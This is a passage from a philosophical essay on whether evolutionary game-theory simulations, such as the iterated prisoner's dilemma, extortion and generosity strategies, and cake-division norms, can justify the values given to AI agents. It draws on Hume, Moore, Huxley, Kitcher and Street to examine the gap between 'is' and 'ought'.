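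Cooperation can return by a similar route. Among permanent defectors, suspicious tit for tat also defects in every round, so it too can spread by chance. Once it makes up about a tenth of the population, a newcomer that cooperates twice before it starts copying earns more than the defectors. The newcomer loses the first round against a suspicious player, but that player then copies its cooperation, and both cooperate from the second round on.

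García and van Veelen prove that every equilibrium in the error-free game has some exit of this kind. In their simulations, where mutation could build strategies of any size, populations of 512 players cycled between cooperation and defection. In populations of more than 500, over 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium followed this indirect route. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, and that the way new strategies arise has more influence on the level of cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) is more hopeful about where selection leads. Both papers could be right about different evolutionary processes, but someone would then have to say which process matters.

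Mistakes hurt tit for tat badly, but they can make other strategies more stable. After an accidental defection, players who retaliate behave differently from players who don't, so their payoffs usually differ too. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. A modified version of tit for tat meets this condition, but so does permanent defection. Errors can therefore stop the drift between strategies, but they don't determine which of these two a population ends up with.

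### How to extort a partner

Until 2012, most game theorists assumed that no simple strategy could force a partner to accept an unfair share. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that some strategies can do this using only the previous round's moves. A player using one of these strategies is called an extortioner. A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds P, and an extortioner can ensure that its surplus is a fixed multiple of its partner's, whatever the partner does. The table gives one strategy that fixes the multiple at three with the standard payoffs.

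| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

To see why it works, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the shares of rounds that end in the first three ways. Over a long match, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. That gives

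(2/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ = (7/26)v₃,

or 4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃. Now subtract three times the partner's surplus from the extortioner's. When both cooperate, the result is 2 − 6 = −4. When only the extortioner cooperates, it is −1 − 12 = −13, and when only the partner does, it is 4 + 3 = 7. Mutual defection contributes nothing. The average difference is therefore −4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃, which the extortioner's switching has already fixed at zero.

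Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and defects in the other four. The extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points a round, and the partner 21/11, or about 1.91. The partner can't do better, because any change that raised its surplus would also have to raise the extortioner's. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 point a round, which lowers the partner's score by 0.91 and the extortioner's by 2.73.

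Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might notice and relent, but not if its strategy is fixed. In their numerical experiments, partners who changed their play in small steps to raise their own scores always ended up cooperating fully. A fivefold extortioner then scored 3.94 points and the partner 1.59.

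People can also gradually give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired people with computer players. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the match was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

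### Extortion and generosity in a population

Extortion does badly once it becomes common. When two threefold extortioners meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player averages 1 point. An extortioner also averages 1 point in a long match against tit for tat, while tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other. Even an unconditional cooperator averages 1.91 points against extortioners, more than the 1 point they get from each other.

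Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a generous counterpart. It cooperates fully with anyone who does the same. If cooperation breaks down, both players fall short of R, and the generous player accepts the larger loss. Let χ be the opponent's shortfall divided by the generous player's. Provided payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom, selection never favours a newcomer over this strategy in a population of N if

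χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

The minimum is about 0.58 in a population of 10 and 0.51 in a population of 100, so in a large population opponents must lose at least about half as much as the generous player does. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 point to give the other player 3, so two cooperators earn 2 each. With χ at 2/3, a permanent defector averages 0.55 against the generous player, which averages −0.18. The defector outscores the generous player but would have earned nearly four times as much by cooperating.

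Stewart and Plotkin started populations of 100 with extortioners, and the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Very small populations favoured extortion and defection. In a population of two, a player gets ahead by outscoring the only other player, even if both do poorly.

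This is some of the best evidence that selection tends to favour what most people would call a virtue. But Stewart and Plotkin also found that the most successful strategy depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available. Generosity does well when everyone's strategy is subject to selection, while extortion does well when one player stays fixed and the other adapts. An AI system that stays the same between updates while its many users adjust to it may be closer to the extortioner's situation.

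### Punishment can hold any norm in place

In larger groups, people often enforce norms by punishing those who break them. This can sustain behavior other than cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) note in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

In a hypothetical group of 20, each member loses 2 points by following a norm. Everyone punishes anyone who breaks it, and each punishment takes half a point from the punisher and 1 point from the offender. Breaking the norm therefore saves 2 points but loses 19. However, Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that members who follow the norm but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who do it. Boyd and Richerson's solution is a strategy of also punishing people who fail to punish. A member who doesn't punish then saves half a point but loses 19. When nearly everyone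 complies, members rarely need to punish, so they lose few points by doing it.

The calculation does not depend on what the norm requires. Members would have the same reason to obey whether the 2 points went towards digging a shared well or burning part of the harvest. Punishment explains why a norm can last once it is common, even if everyone would be better off without it, but not how the norm became common, since a lone punisher among 19 offenders loses 9.5 points and changes little.

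A defender of the argument from simulation could reply that groups with useful norms will outcompete groups with wasteful ones. That may remove some harmful norms, but competition between groups favors whatever helps a group win and doesn't protect outsiders. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, an ethnocentric rule can spread even though agents who follow it cooperate only with their own group.

### Fair and unfair ways to divide a cake

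In Skyrms's cake-division game, most populations came to demand half, but others settled into a mixture of greedy and modest demands. This lets us compare fair and unfair norms directly. A simpler version, in which players can demand a third, a half or two-thirds, shows why the mixture lasts.

Suppose half the players demand a third and half demand two-thirds. The modest players always get their third. The greedy ones get two-thirds when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages a quarter. A few such newcomers therefore cannot spread, even though everyone would get half if they all demanded it.

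Fair division does better when individuals are more likely to meet others who use the same strategy. Newcomers who demand half can invade the mixture once the assortment r exceeds 1/6. Skyrms relied partly on this effect to explain why equal division is so common.

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that the result is robust to some changes in the model but not to others. Fair-minded players gain from meeting one another, but greedy players gain from avoiding one another and finding modest partners, and there is no obvious reason why only the fair-minded should be able to influence whom they meet. When they let greedy players avoid each other, equal division became less likely to evolve. Their objection concerns Skyrms's explanation of fairness, but it matters more for anyone who uses the model to recommend how to behave,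 because the recommendation would depend on an assumption about who meets whom.

In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies players who belong to visible groups and can demand different amounts from each group. Suppose everyone in group A demands two-thirds from members of group B, who demand a third in return. A member of B who asks for half gets nothing, and a member of A who asks for half loses a sixth of the cake. Nobody gains by changing, so the unequal division lasts. The groups need not differ in skill, need or contribution. If they start out alike, which one gets the larger share depends on chance.

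Being in a minority can be a disadvantage in some of these models. If group B is a tenth of the population and people meet at random, its members have nine-tenths of their interactions with group A, while members of A have only a tenth of theirs with B. Members of B therefore learn to accommodate A faster than members of A learn to accommodate B. If modest demands initially bring B's members higher payoffs, they may settle on making them before members of A have learned to ask for less.

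One way to choose between these norms is to ask which produces the most in total. That standard rules out the mixture of greedy and modest players, who waste a third of the cake on average. It also rules out Ana and Ben's schedule, which yields 5.5 points a round between them when they could have 6. But it doesn't distinguish an equal division from O'Connor's unequal one, because both use up the whole cake. To prefer the equal division, we need a standard that depends on who gets what.

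### Could the easiest norm to reach be the right one?

A defender might instead appeal to how often each norm evolves. A norm's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations that lead to it. In Skyrms's ten-slice game, the fair norm's basin covers about 62 per cent of possible starting populations. Perhaps, then, selection favours fairness and the exceptions are bad luck.

The size of a strategy's basin depends on the conditions. Against permanent defection at w = 0.9, tit for tat spreads once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, so its basin covers 94 per cent of the starting points. At w = 0.55, it needs more than 9/13, and defection has the larger basin, with 69 per cent. If we judged norms by the size of their basins, we would then have to recommend defection, even though a population of tit-for-tat players would still earn three times as much as a population of defectors.

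The size of a basin also depends on how the modeller lists the strategies. At w = 2/3, tit for tat displaces permanent defection if it starts with more than a third of the population. If every mixture of the two is equally likely, that happens two-thirds of the time. The modeller could then add a third rule that defects until its opponent has cooperated twice in a row. None of the three rules ever does that against it, so it defects in every round, just like permanent defection. But if every mixture of the three rules is equally likely, tit for tat starts with more than a third only 4/9 of the time. Defection now has the larger basin, although the game and the behaviour in it are the same as before.

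The defender could avoid this problem by using the starting points that real populations are likely to have. That would make the basins more useful for prediction, but it would also make the standard depend on history, since a society that already has an unequal convention will usually start inside that convention's basin.

Developers can still learn something useful from the basin of a norm they chose on other grounds. If we want AI agents to divide gains equally, it helps to know what share of them must do so at the start for the norm to take hold, and how large a disturbance it could then survive. A small basin would be a reason to work harder to establish and protect the norm, or to change the conditions in which the agents meet.

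## What can a simplified simulation tell us about real agents?

The argument from simulated cooperation depends on a strategy that wins in simulation still doing best under realistic conditions. More simulations can't establish this without something to connect the model to the world, and philosophers of science disagree about what that could be. Much of their dispute concerns Axelrod's best-known historical example, the truces between enemy soldiers in the First World War.

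### Truces in the trenches

On parts of the Western Front, British and German soldiers avoided killing each other despite constant pressure from their commanders to fight. They sometimes held their fire at mealtimes or left certain areas alone. The historian Tony Ashworth documented these truces from letters, archives and interviews with veterans. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod explained them as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. He argued that each side gained in the short run by weakening the enemy, but that the same units faced each other long enough for retaliation to make restraint worthwhile.

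Many details of the truces fit the simulation. When one side broke a truce, the other retaliated on a limited scale. Soldiers showed how accurately they could shoot by hitting harmless targets, such as a barn, and experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules. The truces collapsed when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Battalions could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties, and each raid provoked another.

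In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue that tit-for-tat fits the trench truces too loosely to explain them. Breaches were common, whereas two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never defect. Retaliation was also typically three times as strong as the original breach. Soldiers turned the truces into rituals and came to feel morally bound to keep them. Axelrod agreed that this helped the truces last and that his model left it out.

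Most of the front had no truce. Northcott and Alexandrova give Ashworth's estimate as about a quarter of the time, but Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, cites the same pages and gives a third. Ashworth found that truces depended heavily on the kind of unit, and that elite troops rarely made them. The iterated game allows for both quiet and violent stretches, because permanent defection is stable too, but it doesn't predict where each will occur. We could assume that elite soldiers had different payoffs and put valour above survival, but as Arnold points out, we would then be choosing the payoffs to make the model work.

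The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. According to Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), he questions the assumption that shooting at the enemy was in a soldier's own interest. If soldiers were safer holding their fire whatever the other side did, we would not need reciprocity to explain why they held it.

Northcott and Alexandrova also argue that the model taught us nothing new, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One of them wrote a story in which British troops, ordered to carry out a raid, offer the Germans money and a stray dog for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but they hand over the body of a dead comrade on condition that he gets a decent burial, and headquarters is satisfied.

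This evidence partly supports Axelrod. If soldiers reasoned this way, reciprocity probably helped sustain the truces, though we know this from Ashworth's research and not from a tournament. But it doesn't show that the soldiers could have used the model to decide what to do. Northcott and Alexandrova say that such advice is good only if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same goes for advice about AI systems.

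### Possible in a model, possible in the world

Arnold argues that a simulation of this kind proves only that a result is logically possible, meaning that certain assumptions lead to it without contradiction. The result might still be impossible in the real world, or have a different cause there.

One obstacle to applying these simulations to real agents is that small differences in payoffs, which are hard to measure, can change which strategy wins. In one of Arnold's simulations, with seven strategies, tit for tat led after 50 generations with 38 per cent of the population. When R, the reward for mutual cooperation, rose from 3 to 3.5, unconditional cooperation won with the same share. To apply this model to apes that groom each other, a biologist would have to measure how many more offspring an ape leaves because it is groomed, accurately enough to tell a payoff of 3 from one of 3.5.

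The biologist Manfred Milinski made the best-known attempt to find tit for tat in nature. Small fish called sticklebacks sometimes leave the shoal in pairs to inspect a predator. In 1987 Milinski used a mirror to give a stickleback an apparent companion, and found that the fish stopped advancing when the companion seemed to hang back. This looked like reciprocity, but a fish might also advance with a companion simply because it is less likely to be eaten than when alone. Ten years later, Milinski and a colleague concluded that the data were not enough to determine whether the fish were cooperating.

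*How Models Fail* (Arnold 2015) reports that nobody had successfully applied a simulation of the iterated prisoner's dilemma to a real case of cooperation. Northcott and Alexandrova mention a review of animal studies that reached a similarly negative verdict, with a virus as the one exception. Laboratory experiments with people are more common, but behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to banks, firms or armies.

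Some philosophers defend the models by distinguishing the general forces that favour a behaviour from the particular events that produce it. On this view, a historian's account of the trenches would be compatible with Axelrod's. Arnold accepts the distinction but replies that a general explanation must be testable too. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, reviewing Arnold's earlier book *Explaining Altruism*, did not find its arguments convincing enough to support such strong claims.

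### Imaginary worlds that could be real

The economist Robert Sugden has a more favourable view of simple models. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses a model by Thomas Schelling in which two kinds of coin on a grid represent two groups of people. If less than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. The grid usually becomes sharply segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when up to two-thirds of its neighbours are of the other kind.

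Schelling's model shows how segregation could happen without anyone wanting it, so we can't infer from a segregated city that its residents wanted to live apart. Axelrod's tournaments similarly show how cooperation could last among players who care only about their own points. Arnold finds this less surprising, because game theorists already knew the folk theorem. But the folk theorem proves only that cooperative equilibria exist, while the tournaments showed that a simple rule could do well against opponents who had not agreed on an equilibrium.

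Sugden relies on induction to get from what could happen to what probably does happen. If we have seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia, we expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden treats Schelling's grid as another city, an imaginary one that could be real. Its assumptions must be consistent with each other and with what we know about causes, but they need not be accurate in every detail, just as a realistic novel can be true to life although its characters never existed.

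The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a more credible model of some AI agents than of others. Two pricing programs that see only each other's prices are fairly similar to Axelrod's players. Two agents negotiating a contract are much less similar, because they can explain a delay, offer compensation or find another partner. Sugden admits that his account of what makes a model credible is only partial, so people could reasonably disagree about cases in between.

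### Does it help to vary the assumptions?

Robustness analysis can increase confidence in a model by changing its assumptions and checking whether the result persists. The biologist Richard Levins recommended using several models with different simplifications, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the method. Researchers can change the numbers in a model, such as the error rate, or change its structure, for example by letting players leave. They can also rebuild it with a different technique, such as replacing equations for a whole population with a simulation of each individual.

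Rudolf Schüßler changed Axelrod's model by letting players end a match whenever they liked. In a simplified version that Arnold describes, cooperators soon dominated, even though defectors could cheat a partner and leave before being punished. Cooperators stayed with each other, so a defector looking for a new victim mostly met other defectors. This is evidence that cooperation doesn't depend on forcing players to stay together.

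*Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh, 2013) raises a dilemma for checking whether a result stays the same when we replace an unrealistic assumption. If the new assumption is true, we could have used it from the start, and if it is also unrealistic, we still have a false assumption. *Economics as robustness analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2007) offers a reasonable answer: if a result does not depend on a particular assumption, we can't criticise the result just because that assumption is false.

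Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result holds when a model's assumptions change, can remove one objection at a time, but it doesn't test the assumptions that all the models share. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen argue that it cannot make a whole family of models more credible. Houkes and colleagues add that a robust result is evidence about the world only if we have reason to think that an accurate model may be among those tested. For example, many evolutionary models copy whichever strategies score highest. Changing the error rate in all of them would not show what happens when a company copies the AI system its customers like best.

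Testing assumptions separately can also miss failures that occur only in combination. With the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, tit for tat resists every newcomer. It still does if T rises from 5 to 5.5, or if w falls to 0.8. But with both changes, it no longer resists an alternator, which expects about 15.3 points against tit for tat, while tit-for-tat players expect 15 from each other. Ten assumptions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, and changing one assumption at a time from a starting case covers only 21 of them.

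Varying a few assumptions can show that a result doesn't depend on one simplification. This supports the premise about realistic conditions only if those conditions fall within the range of combinations tested. When a result fails, researchers can learn which assumption it depended on, as Huberman and Glance did when they had players on a grid change strategy at different times rather than all at once.

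### Explaining, warning and checking

A simulation can help explain a norm, show that a norm may collapse, or test whether a value chosen on other grounds can survive. These uses need different evidence. Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a company under repeated agreements with suppliers' agents. Its developer is considering a rule that the agent should forgive a supplier's first breach but stop cooperating for good after a second.

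**Explaining.** Suppose many purchasing agents already follow this rule, and in a simulation forgiving agents outscore unforgiving ones because they recover from mistakes. To show that this is why real agents forgive, we would need records of developers trying both kinds of agent and keeping the forgiving ones because they earned more. We would also have to rule out other explanations, such as that the agents learned to forgive from human writing, or that a lawyer told developers to allow for late deliveries. The simulation also couldn't explain how an agent came to recognise a breach because, as *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation* (2018) points out, the players in these models already have the ability to cooperate or defect.

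A **warning** requires less evidence, because the model only has to show a plausible way of failing. If keeping an agreement counts as cooperation and breaking it as defection, with the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, two agents that follow the rule and never breach expect 30 points each. A supplier that breaches in the first round and then behaves well expects 5 + 27 = 32. If the other side breaches in the first round, an agent expects 1 + 27 = 28 if it also breaches and 27 if it keeps the agreement.

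Because nobody punishes a first breach, the opening round becomes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which breaching gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. This holds for any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S and any w, so the developer need not measure them precisely to take the warning seriously. But it does matter whether suppliers' agents could discover the rule and would exploit it.

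**Checking.** Now suppose the developer wants the agent to forgive because it is unfair to end a relationship over an honest mistake. The simulation did not supply this reason, but it can help to test whether a forgiving rule would last. The warning suggests forgiving a first breach only when it looks accidental. Let d be the chance that the agent recognises a deliberate breach, after which both sides defect for good. If accidents are rare, a deliberate breach doesn't pay so long as

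d × w(R − P)/(1 − w) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs, the agent must recognise at least one in nine deliberate breaches when w = 0.9, and at least two in three when w = 0.6.

To use this result, the developer would have to measure how likely each supplier is to return, what it gains from a breach and what it loses when cooperation ends. These gains and losses must be measured in terms of whatever guides the supplier's agent, which may not be profit. The developer would also need to know how often agreements fail by accident and how often the agent mistakes an accident for a deliberate breach, since each such mistake ends a good relationship. It matters too whether a supplier can return under a new name, because that would hide its earlier breaches. Finally, the developer would need to know which other rules are in use and how companies decide which agents to keep.

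These measurements must be precise enough to settle the question. In *The Dark Side of the Force* (2006), Arnold says that a simulation has explanatory power only if it includes every relevant cause and its results stay stable within the margin of measurement error. The stability requirement also makes sense for checking a rule. If the agent recognises half of all deliberate breaches, the rule deters them only when w is at least 2/3. If the developer knows only that w is between 0.6 and 0.9, they can't tell whether the rule deters breaches. They could then collect better data on repeat business, or run a small trial to see whether suppliers start to breach more often.

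## Can an obligation be derived from fitness?

A simulation of cooperation measures fitness, the rate at which a strategy gets copied. To draw a conclusion about how developers should train AI systems, a defender of the argument also needs the premise that people ought to adopt whatever does best by a measure of what matters. If "what matters" covers everything of moral importance, hardly anyone will object to the premise, but it is very hard to show that points in a game measure all of that. If it means fitness alone, the premise is a substantial moral claim of a kind that philosophers were questioning long before computer tournaments existed.

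### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would reason for some time about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without comment to "ought" and "ought not". He thought the switch mattered because "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who uses it should explain how it can follow from premises that don't contain that relation.

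Hume's point is that facts alone don't entail an "ought". "Tit for tat scored highest" doesn't entail "developers ought to train AI systems to play tit for tat", and neither does a longer list of scores. The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that developers ought to train AI systems to do whatever scores highest, but anyone who wants the conclusion must defend that premise with something other than scores. Hume's point doesn't show that the premise is false, or that facts have no place in ethics.

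Logicians have found exceptions to the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", but they aren't useful. In 1960 Arthur Prior pointed out that any statement entails the same statement followed by "or" and any other statement. "Tit for tat won" therefore entails "Either tit for tat won or developers ought to train AI systems to lie." This conclusion contains an "ought", but the inference would be just as valid with "tell the truth" in place of "lie", so it gives developers no guidance.

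In 1964, John Searle made a serious attempt to derive an obligation from facts. Suppose Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Searle argued that Jones has then made a promise, that a promise places him under an obligation, and that he therefore ought to pay. Critics replied that this reasoning relies on an unstated rule that people ought to keep their promises. Even if Searle was right, his argument doesn't show that obligations can be derived from fitness. Two programs that play tit for tat have promised each other nothing, and Jones would still owe the money if people who keep promises were dying out.

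Hume also argued that wrongness cannot consist merely in a relation between things. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who kills a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. A three-line program that defects against a cooperator gains at the other's expense, as a swindler does, but it has done nothing wrong. Hume thought we find vice only when we look to our own feeling of disapproval. If so, the payoff table leaves out whatever makes real betrayal wrong.

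### Spencer's mutual aid and Huxley's thief

Attempts to derive a morality of cooperation from evolution predate Axelrod's tournaments by about a century. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer held that conduct evolves as people come to live closer together, and that it "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and depends more on "co-operation and mutual aid". G. E. Moore quotes this passage in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and objects that Spencer had tried to show only that such conduct is more evolved. Moore grants that Spencer elsewhere supplies a missing premise, that more evolved conduct is better so long as life is pleasant on the whole. But that premise is a claim about what is good, and evidence about evolution would not establish it.

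The biologist T. H. Huxley, a famous defender of Darwin, had already attacked the "ethics of evolution" in a public lecture in 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved but pointed out that immoral feelings had too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the climate cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Seth reports in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, written the same year, that Huxley's conclusion sounded almost like a recantation from a pioneer of evolution, and that Spencer criticised it in a published letter.

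Huxley also claimed that goodness requires conduct opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. Simulations of cooperation cast doubt on this, since reciprocators can drive out defectors, and Huxley wrote in a note that social life among bees and birds is part of evolution. But he was still right that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. When w, the chance of another round, falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the fittest strategy changes from tit for tat to permanent defection, just as a colder climate would favour lichens in Huxley's example. We can't infer from either result which population we should want.

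### Could "good" mean "promotes cooperation"?

A defender could try to close Hume's gap with a definition. If "good" meant "promotes cooperation", then showing that tit for tat promotes cooperation would also show that it is good.

Moore replies to definitions like this with his open question argument, which he gives in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, another chapter of the same book. One of his examples defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". If that were what the word meant, someone who asked "Is it good to desire to desire this?" would only be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thinks we can easily tell that the question means something else. He argues that the same will happen with any definition, because we can always sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. He concludes that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define.

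Two companies that fix prices are cooperating, because each could gain by undercutting the other but keeps its prices high. Someone who said their arrangement wasn't good might be mistaken, but they wouldn't be misusing the word "good".

Hume objects to drawing a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, and Moore objects to defining "good" as some other property. A defender can avoid both objections by proposing, as a moral principle and not a definition, that whatever promotes cooperation is good. This principle supplies the moral premise that Hume requires. Moore even allows that what we desire to desire may always be good, as long as this isn't taken as the meaning of the word. The defender still has to give a reason to accept the principle.

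Moore's argument also has limits. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Likewise, "good" and "promotes cooperation" could differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Fisher's *The open question argument* begins with two contrasting verdicts on Moore. In 1939 William Frankena called the charge of a "naturalistic fallacy" an "ingenious trick", objecting that we can't call a definition a fallacy until we have shown that it is wrong. In 1992 Stephen Darwall and two colleagues wrote that "Moore was on to something". They suggested that the question stays open because judgements about what is good are supposed to guide action, and we can imagine a clear-headed person who sees that an act has some natural property but doesn't see that as a reason to do it. Moore's own view, that goodness is not a natural property, is being revived after long neglect,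 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*.

Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Someone who identifies goodness with promoting cooperation should likewise be able to explain the moral judgements we are most confident about, including judgements about unfair cooperation.

### Ethics as a branch of biology

Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, reject the barrier between "is" and "ought". They argue that inherited rules of mental development dispose people to find some actions right and others wrong, and that these dispositions evolved because they led people to help relatives and exchange favours. They also argue that people function better if their genes deceive them into believing in an objective morality. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*,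 opens with a blunter statement from the two men that ethics is "an illusion" that makes us good cooperators. Ruse and Wilson still expect knowledge of how moral feelings arise to lead to generally accepted rules of conduct.

It's hard to see how both claims could help the defender. If the sense of obligation is a useful illusion, learning where it came from gives nobody a new reason to obey it. Epoché Magazine's *Can Evolution Debunk Our Moral Beliefs* discusses the example of incest avoidance. Biology may well explain why people who grow up together rarely want each other as partners, but that explanation doesn't settle whether the law should forbid a marriage between adopted siblings.

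The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised this programme in *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics* (1994). He distinguishes four things biology might do: explain how people came to make moral judgements, supply facts that lead to new conclusions when combined with principles we already hold, settle whether morality is objective, and provide new basic principles. Kitcher has no objection to the first two, but he argues that Wilson moved from them to the more ambitious last two without adequate support.

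Kitcher tests whether biology can provide basic moral principles by considering one based on Wilson's earlier work, that people should do whatever the survival of the human gene pool requires. Suppose that after a catastrophe our species will survive only if two particular people have children, and one of them refuses. Under this principle, the other should use force. Most of us would reject the principle before accepting that, so we must be judging it by moral standards that don't come from it.

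Even if Ruse and Wilson are right about people, their view gives us no reason to think that a population of programs would evolve values that AI systems ought to have. They describe human moral premises as the product of an "idiosyncratic genetic history", but an AI system has no genetic history. Ruse and Wilson also see no evidence that any premises would be best for every civilised species.

### Bridge premises and an unequal cake

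More recent writers have proposed other ways to connect cooperation with obligation. A useful test of these proposals is the stable but unjust convention in Cailin O'Connor's model, in which members of group A take two-thirds of every cake they share with members of group B.

Suppose first that goodness is promoting cooperation, as water is H₂O. The unequal convention then looks as good as an equal one, because both divide the whole cake every time. Protesting by demanding half also looks wrong for a member of B, because each protest makes a division fail until enough members of A back down. Defining goodness as promoting *fair* cooperation gives a better answer. But then the good convention differs from the bad one in being fair, and we cannot determine what is fair from fitness because both conventions are stable.

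The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry defends a theory called morality as cooperation, a name it shares with the essays on LessWrong. It holds that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Curry and two colleagues (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of 962 cases, the behaviour was recorded as good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a sign of dominance.

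This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperative behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Curry's list also supports conflicting verdicts on the unequal division of the cake. The convention breaks the rule about dividing disputed goods fairly, but if members of B regard members of A as their superiors, accepting a third of the cake counts as deference, which is also on the list. We need a further standard to decide which rule matters more.

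In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006), Curry replies to philosophers who think Hume or Moore ruled out projects like this. He separates eight mistakes that people have called the naturalistic fallacy and argues that none rules out an ethics based on evolved human desires. Hume himself based morality on human passions, so Curry has a point. If people want the common good, facts about cooperation can tell them how to get it. But the obligation then depends on those desires as well as on what works. A simulated player has no such desires, and the spread of its strategy doesn't give them to anyone else.

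In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher describes ethics as a social technology that our ancestors invented to deal with "altruism failures", occasions when people did not respond to each other's needs and wishes. On his account, an ethical code makes progress when it performs this function better. This handles the cake example well, because A's members are ignoring what B's members want, which is an altruism failure.

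Kitcher describes the original function of ethics as remedying failures to respond to other people. A biologist explaining why an ethical code spread might instead say that groups with the code won more wars. Kitcher does not treat spreading as progress, so his account offers little support to someone who wants to derive values from a simulation. A sceptic can also ask why ethics should keep serving its original function, and Kitcher has to persuade the sceptic that remedying these failures is still worthwhile. Many of us would agree, but our reason would be that we already care about other people.

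William Casebeer comes closer to the bridge premise the argument needs. In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), he argues that moral facts are facts about function. A heart ought to pump blood because pumping blood explains why selection has kept hearts, and Casebeer thinks we can similarly find out how people ought to live. Applied to norms, this view implies that a norm is correct when it does whatever explains its recent survival.

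The unequal convention passes that test. It lasts because it lets two groups divide cakes without conflict, and it does this perfectly. Casebeer could reasonably reply that people have functions too, and that the convention may stop members of B from flourishing. But the convention also helps members of A flourish, so we would need a rule for weighing one group against the other. And a function isn't always worth performing. A newly hatched cuckoo functions well when it pushes all of its host's eggs out of the nest. Permanent defectors in a simulation with w = 0.4 survive because they exploit their partners, so exploitation is their function in the same sense.

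### Is an evolutionary origin evidence of moral truth?

Success in a simulation may be evidence that a value is correct, even if it does not make the value correct. This requires correct values to be more likely to succeed than incorrect ones. Suppose we think a value has an even chance of being correct, and that correct values win a simulation 60 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 30 per cent. If the value wins, the probability that it is correct rises from one half to two thirds. If both kinds win equally often, the probability stays at one half. To estimate the two rates, we would already need to know which values are correct, or have some reason to think that selection favours them.

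Sharon Street doubts that we have such a reason, even for values that evolved in people. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs the argument at realists, who think that some truths about value hold whatever attitudes anyone has. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the truths about value or that it had one.
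3. If it had none, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it had one, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of the relation.

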